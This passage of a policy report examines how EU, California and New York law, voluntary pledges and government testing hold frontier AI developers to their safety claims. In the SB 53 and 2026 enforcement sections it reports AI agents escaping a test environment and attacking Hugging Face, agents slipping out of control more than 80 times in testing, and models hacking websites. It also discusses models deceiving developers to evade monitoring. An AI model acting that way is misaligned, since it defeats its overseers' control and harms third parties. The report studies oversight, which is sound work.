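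The Act covers models that a company keeps for itself less fully. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. The duty to assess systemic risk does include risks that arise during development. But the law's main obligations apply to models on the EU market, and a company might never sell the system it uses to speed up its own research.

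### How the AI Office has used its powers

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and issue fines. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff at the end of July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That may be enough to read the model reports closely, but is probably too few to repeat most of the developers' tests.

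The office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

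Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the requests from the companies' side in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He found the office very cooperative before August, and reads the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents ready. Each request was titled "Simple request for information", which he considers an understatement.

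According to Mondaq, a model provider that ignores a request or gives inaccurate, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. If the answers are insufficient, the office can test the model itself, and in serious cases it can restrict the model's availability in the EU. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the data company Veeam, expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He argues that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a fine.

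The AI Office also needs outsiders to tell it when a document is wrong. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels the office has opened for this. Employees and contractors of model providers can report anonymously through a secure inbox. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain that its provider has broken the rules. Anyone can use the general complaints tool, but it does not cover the obligations on general-purpose models. A researcher who finds a false statement about bioweapons tests in a developer's published summary would therefore have no formal channel for reporting it, unless they worked for the developer or built on its model.

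### From a federal reporting rule to state laws

The US federal government also briefly required reports. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The reports had to cover their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports in 2024 but never finished the regulation, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

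California and New York later adopted the same compute threshold. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared state bills up to June 2026. It reported that the most demanding bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. As a result, much of what the state laws require was already in the safety frameworks and system cards that the leading developers published.

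### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes its approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. Every frontier developer has basic duties under the law, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, called large frontier developers, have to do considerably more.

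SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework on its website. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased model weights and uses outside evaluators. The company sets its own risk thresholds, so it can choose lenient ones. But it must follow the framework once it has published it, which lets the state enforce a voluntary commitment.

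A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Smaller developers can limit the report to basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part.

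Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries cover some of what filings in China and the EU mostly leave out. Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law exempts the summaries and incident reports from public records requests, but from 2027 the public will get an anonymised annual overview of the incidents.

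The definitions are narrow. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack injured nobody, so whether the law required a report may depend on how one interprets the deception clause.

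SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not misrepresent how far they follow their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are not violations, which protects a developer whose careful tests turn out to be wrong. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. That sum is small for companies of this size, and the prospect of a public lawsuit may matter more to them.

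### New York registers companies

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two laws now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way.

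New York also requires large developers to register. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened an online portal on 10 November 2026, and that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have until 1 January to register. DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the portal.

New York registers the company rather than its models. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a disclosure statement with the developer's name and business names, its office addresses, three contact people and its main owners. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5%, while a publicly traded one lists only holders of 50% or more and so will often have no one to list. The company renews the statement every two years, or earlier if the details change or a frontier model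 gets a new owner. It could release several new models between renewals without having to mention them. DIGIT will publish the list of companies that have filed and charge them for the cost of running the system.

Section 1428 resembles a licensing rule in one respect, since it forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. But it gives no grounds for refusing a complete statement because a model is dangerous. It allows DIGIT to decide what other information the statement must contain, so the form could grow, as China's did. But the office would probably face a legal challenge if it tried to turn the form into a test that models must pass before launch.

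New York learns about models through the other reports. Large developers will send DIGIT summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, due within 30 days of the end of each quarter according to the National Law Review (2026). IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, which follows the statute's wording closely, refers to a summary of "any assessment" of that risk, though some news reports describe quarterly assessments. A company that did only a superficial assessment would have little to summarise, and having to file a summary would not in itself improve the assessment.

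A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. It cannot wait for its investigation to finish, but it can amend the report later. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. As in California, the developer must give a warning within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life.

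DIGIT will have some help finding false or missing reports. Members of the public can report suspected incidents, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, and the office will publish a yearly summary of what it receives. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks. The centre's usefulness will depend on whether it sees only the published frameworks or also the evidence behind them.

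A company that fails to file a disclosure statement, or to correct false information in it, faces a fine of $1,000 a day. A year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers. For more serious failures by a large developer, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to the National Law Review, these failures include certain misleading statements, missing reports and not following the company's own framework. Private individuals cannot sue under the act. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

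Illinois has passed a third law of this type, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its requirements resemble California's, but it also requires independent audits.

Sources disagree about how much the state laws differ. Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, claimed in the governor's announcement, EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, that the act went significantly beyond SB 53. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the 72-hour reporting deadline a marked departure that creates another separate state standard while the Trump administration wants a single federal one. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, consider the differences meaningful but minor, and the convergence more important. For checking safety claims, they seem to be right,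 because a developer can publish the same framework and transparency report in both states. The shorter deadline mainly changes how soon officials hear about an accident.

| | European Union | California | New York (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that triggers the duties | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Notification or registration | Each model, within two weeks | None | The company, every two years |
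| Safety framework | To the AI Office, under the Code | Published | Published |
| Report on a new model | Model report to the AI Office, under the Code | Public transparency report | Public transparency report |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Summary of internal-use risk | No separate summary | Every three months | Every three months |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

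### Alleged breaches in 2026

The first public disputes under SB 53 have concerned OpenAI. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not apply the extra safeguards that the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

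A second complaint, about missing information, followed in September, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May. Under the framework, as described in Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), OpenAI is to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The model should receive a level from one to three for each danger, which determines the safeguards OpenAI has committed to apply. The Midas Project could find no such levels for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra.

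OpenAI denies breaking the law. It evaluated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it regards as the foundation of its approach to severe risks. It says the newer framework explains how those practices correspond to legal requirements. OpenAI gave Astra the highest possible rating for cybersecurity risk under the older framework, so it did not hide that the model was dangerous.

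This defence is more convincing for cyberattacks than for loss of control. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment of loss of control. Astra's system card does discuss whether people can control the model, and describes real-time monitoring for misaligned behaviour. But it gives no level for this risk, so a reader cannot tell which safeguards OpenAI's own rules required or whether the company applied them. SB 53 requires a summary of the assessments made under the framework, so the complaint has some basis in the law's text. Anyone who reads the system card can see that the levels are missing, but only OpenAI or an investigator could establish whether the company assigned them internally and left them out.

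California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. According to the complaint, hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. The suit relies on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which shows that a state can challenge a misleading safety claim without a special AI law.

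According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI responded that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, and that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major lab has identified. A court has yet to test the allegations. The California Attorney General states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that emerged from the dispute and that outsiders could not have found in a system card. He also complains that the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

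## What have AI developers promised voluntarily, and who can hold them to it?

The safety frameworks and system cards that California now requires began as voluntary practices. Since 2023, the leading developers have signed public pledges to test their models, publish what they learn and involve outsiders. The pledges have become more specific about outside scrutiny, but none gives anyone the power to punish a company that breaks it, so anyone who wants to enforce a pledge has to rely on the law.

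### The pledges from 2023 to 2026

On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced commitments from seven American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous abilities, a practice known as red-teaming. They also agreed to protect their model weights and publish more about their models' capabilities and limitations. The promises covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so they did not apply to a new model that only matched the best existing ones.

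Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the text of the commitments did not explain how red-teaming results would affect decisions to release a model. A company could therefore have complied by hiring a red team and ignoring its findings. The text also did not specify whether outside experts would test the final version or an earlier one that might still change.

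In May 2024 sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, they promised to define which risks they would consider unacceptable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks sufficiently. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, so outsiders could check whether it had met the deadline. But a company could withhold details if it judged that publishing them would increase risk, or that their commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit. Governments and other "trusted actors" were still supposed to get more detail.

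Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signers in Seoul. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made similar commitments through a national industry alliance. They promised to red-team their models, set up safety teams, and be open about what their models can and cannot do. Red-teaming could reveal some of the severe risks that the CAC's filing doesn't cover, but a company can complete the filing without showing that it has kept these promises.

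The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is more specific about outside scrutiny. President Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of control the companies agreed to. The companies will monitor what their models can do and whether the models break into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an outside "auditor or evaluator" will check it independently. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

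The outside check could amount to an independent audit, but the accord doesn't guarantee one. An audit needs stated criteria, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or set a single method of testing. The companies will work out the standards in regular meetings with each other. The outsider reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers includes a promise to publish the findings. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators also described the limits of their science, and the report found that without uniform rules they face an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that it creates no new legal requirements.

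Six weeks later, on 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* lists the countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The US Treasury Secretary and the leaders of Britain and Japan joined the talks, but their governments are not on the list.

The developers who signed the Paris Call promised to inform the public about known risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and build ways to shut the models down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format in a shared public repository, which would make models much easier to compare than separate system cards do. But *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the promise of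 outside testing applies only "where appropriate" and that the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call is too weak. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not sign.

Among the developers in the table below, only OpenAI and Anthropic have signed every pledge.

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
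|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral | No | Yes | No | Yes |

### How a safety framework makes a promise testable

It is hard to tell whether a company has broken a promise to reduce risks "sufficiently", because the signers never agreed how much would be sufficient. Safety frameworks are supposed to solve this problem. In a good one, the company names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, explains how it will test for it, and commits to a response if a model reaches the threshold.

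OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement, meaning the use of models to speed up AI research. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. Staff look for signs of this with automated tests and, where necessary, more detailed studies, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence. If a model reaches High, OpenAI has to meet a stricter security standard, because a thief could use the model to speed up their own AI research. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, meaning it could carry out AI research entirely on its own, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

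An outsider can check parts of this. OpenAI declared that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High for self-improvement, so the stricter security standard should now apply, and anyone can ask whether it does. No such standard existed before 2023. But only someone with access to the company can find out whether OpenAI meets the standard.

The threshold leaves a lot to OpenAI's judgment. No test score corresponds to a very capable engineer, and OpenAI holds the best evidence of how much the model helps its researchers. For models that reach High, the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment, repeating the vague word from the Seoul commitments. The advisory group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex showed that even the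 scope of a required response can be open to interpretation.

A numerical threshold is easier to argue about, but applying it still takes judgment, as in the dispute over whether Mythos 5.2 had doubled the speed of Anthropic's AI progress. Developers have good reason not to tie a decision to one score, because they often discover that a test was too easy or measured the wrong thing, and a rigid rule would force them to act on the result anyway. But when a decision depends on judgment, an outsider can rarely prove that a developer has broken its own rule.

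Developers can also revise their own commitments. In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and added that it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said that if it did so, it would acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Under such a clause, one careless company could still lower the standard for others that had promised to be careful. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days, but it does not prevent the developer from weakening its promise.

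### Letting governments test before release

Developers have also agreed to give governments early access to their models. If the access is good enough, governments can check a safety claim more directly than they could from a published framework.

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, several developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, test their models before deployment. Computer Weekly cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four major developers had not yet given the institute this access. The institute had no legal power to demand it. Cooperation improved later that year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

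The American institute, now called CAISI and part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give it versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use knowledge about weapons that they could not share with a company's ordinary staff.

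CAISI's position is less secure than this list suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May that the centre lacked permanent legal standing and that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, had lost the job of director after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. If CAISI's leadership depends on such disputes, the centre may find it hard to give a verdict that the White House dislikes.

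In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) doubts CAISI's independence from the industry because it works through voluntary agreements and describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. She accepts that its security evaluations may be rigorous and identifies no result that companies influenced. Her more persuasive objection is that a review without consequences is not real oversight. NIST's announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements", so a developer that receives a worrying result can still release the model.

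In June 2026 the Trump administration set up a separate scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to develop a classified test of these abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence or approval process. Because the scheme is about cyberattacks, a model that could help make a biological weapon might not be covered.

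*New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, says that taking part in the framework may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out could attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation. It adds that the administration had earlier considered a 90-day review.

So far the public has had little chance to apply such pressure. The White House finalised the scheme's terms in August and kept them confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI submitted its Astra model, but nobody has to publish the results or name the participating companies. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration still declined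 to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Customers therefore cannot tell whether the government has tested a model or what it found.

The plans could still change. Trump has created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which held its first official meeting on 15 October and has until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the task force's leaders will build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. Federal review before release remains voluntary for now.

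### How a promise becomes enforceable

A company can break a voluntary promise without breaking the law, but if it used the promise to win customers, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, may be able to sue it for unfair or deceptive practices. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The agency does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

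In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models had hacked into websites in the preceding months (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, demand records of safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). The agency can use these records to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. It also set out to compel senior executives to testify under oath. None of the voluntary pledges gives outsiders comparable access.

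An investigation does not establish that either company did anything wrong. Consumer law also fits some safety claims better than others. If a developer advertises that its agents stay within the permissions a customer gives them, the claim clearly matters to the customer. It would be harder to show that people subscribed to a chatbot because of a bioweapons threshold in a framework few of them had read. But the FTC can also act against unfair practices even when a company has made no false statement, as it has against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to protect consumers' data.

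The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes the task force as aimed more at American leadership in AI than at regulation, so it is unclear how far he would take a case. The task force's chair, Jay Clayton, argues in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* that existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with harms from AI. States can use their own consumer laws if federal officials do not act. California has done so over the attack on Hugging Face, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over the safety of young ChatGPT users.

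Securities law protects investors in a similar way. When a company lists its shares in the United States, people who buy them in the offering can sue over a materially false statement in the listing documents, usually without proving that the company meant to mislead them. This gives lawyers a strong reason to check those documents carefully. Anthropic, for example, disclosed more about AI-accelerated progress in its listing papers than in its system card. But investors can recover only losses on their shares, and a false claim about a danger to the public may not affect the share price until something goes wrong.

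Contracts can be more precise. A hospital or government department that buys access to a model could require the developer to follow its published framework, report incidents and give an auditor access. If the developer didn't comply, the customer could cancel the contract or claim damages. Large customers have the bargaining power to ask for such terms, but ordinary subscribers have to accept the developer's standard ones. Members of the public harmed by a model are usually not parties to the contract and cannot enforce it.

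State laws such as SB 53 are the most direct way to hold large developers to their promises, because they require them to follow the frameworks they publish. An attorney general does not have to show that a broken promise misled a customer or cost an investor money. The EU's Code of Practice works somewhat similarly for the companies that sign it. Developers may promise less as a result. A company that commits to a specific test by a specific date can be in breach if it misses the date, but it faces much less risk if it commits only to "appropriate testing".

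Each of these routes depends on where a company repeats its promise. No one is responsible for enforcing the Seoul pledge not to develop a model whose risks are too high. But California can enforce the pledge if a large developer copies it into its framework, and the FTC may be able to if the developer repeats it in an advertisement.

### The case for voluntary commitments

Voluntary commitments are quicker to obtain than binding rules and easier to revise. The White House obtained its first set about eight months after the release of ChatGPT, while the federal reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 never took effect. NIST says it drafted its testing agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. A law that had named the best tests of 2023 would now require developers to run tests that every leading model passes.

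Developers also know things that legislators don't, such as which measurements are feasible and how long they take. When several companies publish frameworks, others can see which ideas work before a law requires them. California and New York developed much of their AI laws this way.

Voluntary commitments can also cover companies in different countries more easily than laws can. The Seoul signers included companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and no single legislature could have imposed duties on all of them. Because the companies signed the same text, outsiders can at least ask each of them the same questions, even if the answers differ in quality.

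Few supporters of voluntary commitments think they are enough. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who welcomed the Seoul commitments, said at the time that regulation would have to accompany them. Hatheway argues that self-regulation fails when commercial incentives conflict with public safety, which is when a promise matters most. The case for flexibility is also weaker for some promises than for others. There is a reason to let developers experiment with ways to measure whether a model could escape human control, because nobody yet knows the best one, but reporting a serious accident within a few days requires no new science.

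In 2023 Ee and O'Brien asked whether commitments would become a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it. State regulation has mostly built on them. At the federal level, the September accord gave the White House an alternative to regulation, though its signers acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

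## Have developers kept their voluntary commitments?

The first of these pledges is more than three years old, so researchers have had time to compare what companies promised with what they did. Most of their evidence comes from the companies' own publications, so the grades they give may not reflect how the companies behave.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined 16 companies. Seven made the commitments in July 2023, eight more, including IBM and Nvidia, that September, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, which were specific promises such as red-teaming by outsiders. A company earned a point for an indicator if it had published evidence of compliance by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations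 of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement, since nobody had defined what it takes to "protect children" or "advance privacy".

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with four (13%). The average was 52%. The companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that joined in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish their evidence, so the researchers suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. That seems likely, because the White House asked every company for essentially the same promises, and a pledge to protect model weights means little to a company that mostly builds products on other companies' models.

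Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17% and 11 of the 16 scoring zero. This commitment has three indicators: security measures for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two points each. A table in the earlier draft gives an average of 23% because it awarded Palantir all three points on the grounds that Palantir does not train frontier models. Counting Palantir as zero lowers the average to 17%. With so few companies and indicators, the choice of how to score one company on a commitment that hardly applies to it can noticeably change the average.

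A score of zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing. Nvidia scored zero for insider-threat detection because it had not clearly disclosed that it used tools for that purpose, although it sells them. It may have had no programme, or a good one that it did not disclose for security reasons.

High scores can mislead too. Meta's partnerships with two child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers knew this, but their rule was to credit a constructive step even if the company also did something that contradicted it. Watermarking, the commitment to make AI-generated images and sound identifiable, had the highest average, at 92%. Many companies got full marks for it because their main models didn't generate images or sound.

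An average of 52% therefore means companies had published acceptable evidence for about half of what they promised. The share of promises they kept could be higher or lower. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify. Anthropic had already set up a web page listing its commitments beside the actions it says it took, so critics at least know which claims to check.

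### Who published a safety framework after Seoul?

The Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework is easier to check, because it only requires seeing whether the document exists. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twenty signers, including four that joined after the original sixteen. The British government added these four to its official list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, on 7 February 2025. The deadline for publishing was the Paris summit, which began three days later, so they may have had little time to prepare.

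By December 2025, twelve signers had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, and all three Chinese signers (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signers that failed to publish a framework, presumably including IBM and Samsung.

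The most advanced developers had the least to do, since for them the pledge mostly meant continuing an existing practice. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI that December, and Google DeepMind a few days before the Seoul summit. Others, such as Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs in the days around the Paris deadline. An early 2025 edition of METR's list includes only a draft from xAI and nothing from Nvidia, one of the newcomers.

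The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, still lists Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) as signers without a published framework. By then, both were more than a year late. Mistral has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, so the AI Office may know more about its practices than the public does.

### How independent graders rated the frameworks

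*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) rated the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. No company scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. Phrases such as "may consider" earned less credit than firm commitments.

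These scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately ambitious. AI developers have had a few years to develop their methods, compared with decades for aviation and nuclear power. But most companies could have promised much more by copying their peers. A company that matched the best practice among them on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence available by 3 June 2026. The table compares their grades for safety frameworks with the percentages from Stelling and colleagues.

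| Seoul signer | Framework published | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | Yes | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | Yes | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | Yes | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | Yes | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Yes, final version in August 2025 | 16% | D |
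| Nvidia | Yes, after the deadline | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | Yes | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | Yes | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | Yes | 8% | Not graded |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No | Not rated | D- |
| Mistral | No | Not rated | F |

Both sets of graders ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second but disagreed about whether Meta or Google DeepMind was third. Stelling and colleagues looked only at the text of the frameworks, and Meta's contained more explicit commitments about modelling threats and monitoring released models. The institute's experts, who had broader evidence, praised Meta's threat modelling but found its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate.

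Neither rating can establish whether a company follows its framework. Stelling and colleagues checked only whether a commitment was present, so a company could earn credit for a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model. They disclose that their employer, the non-profit SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which placed third. They also rated a version of Anthropic's framework that the company replaced in February 2026.

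The institute had to assume that official company reports were truthful. It lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, citing Anthropic's own survey response, and those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind as still in progress. An outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI is behind Meta or has a stricter definition of implementation.

### Late access and missing reports

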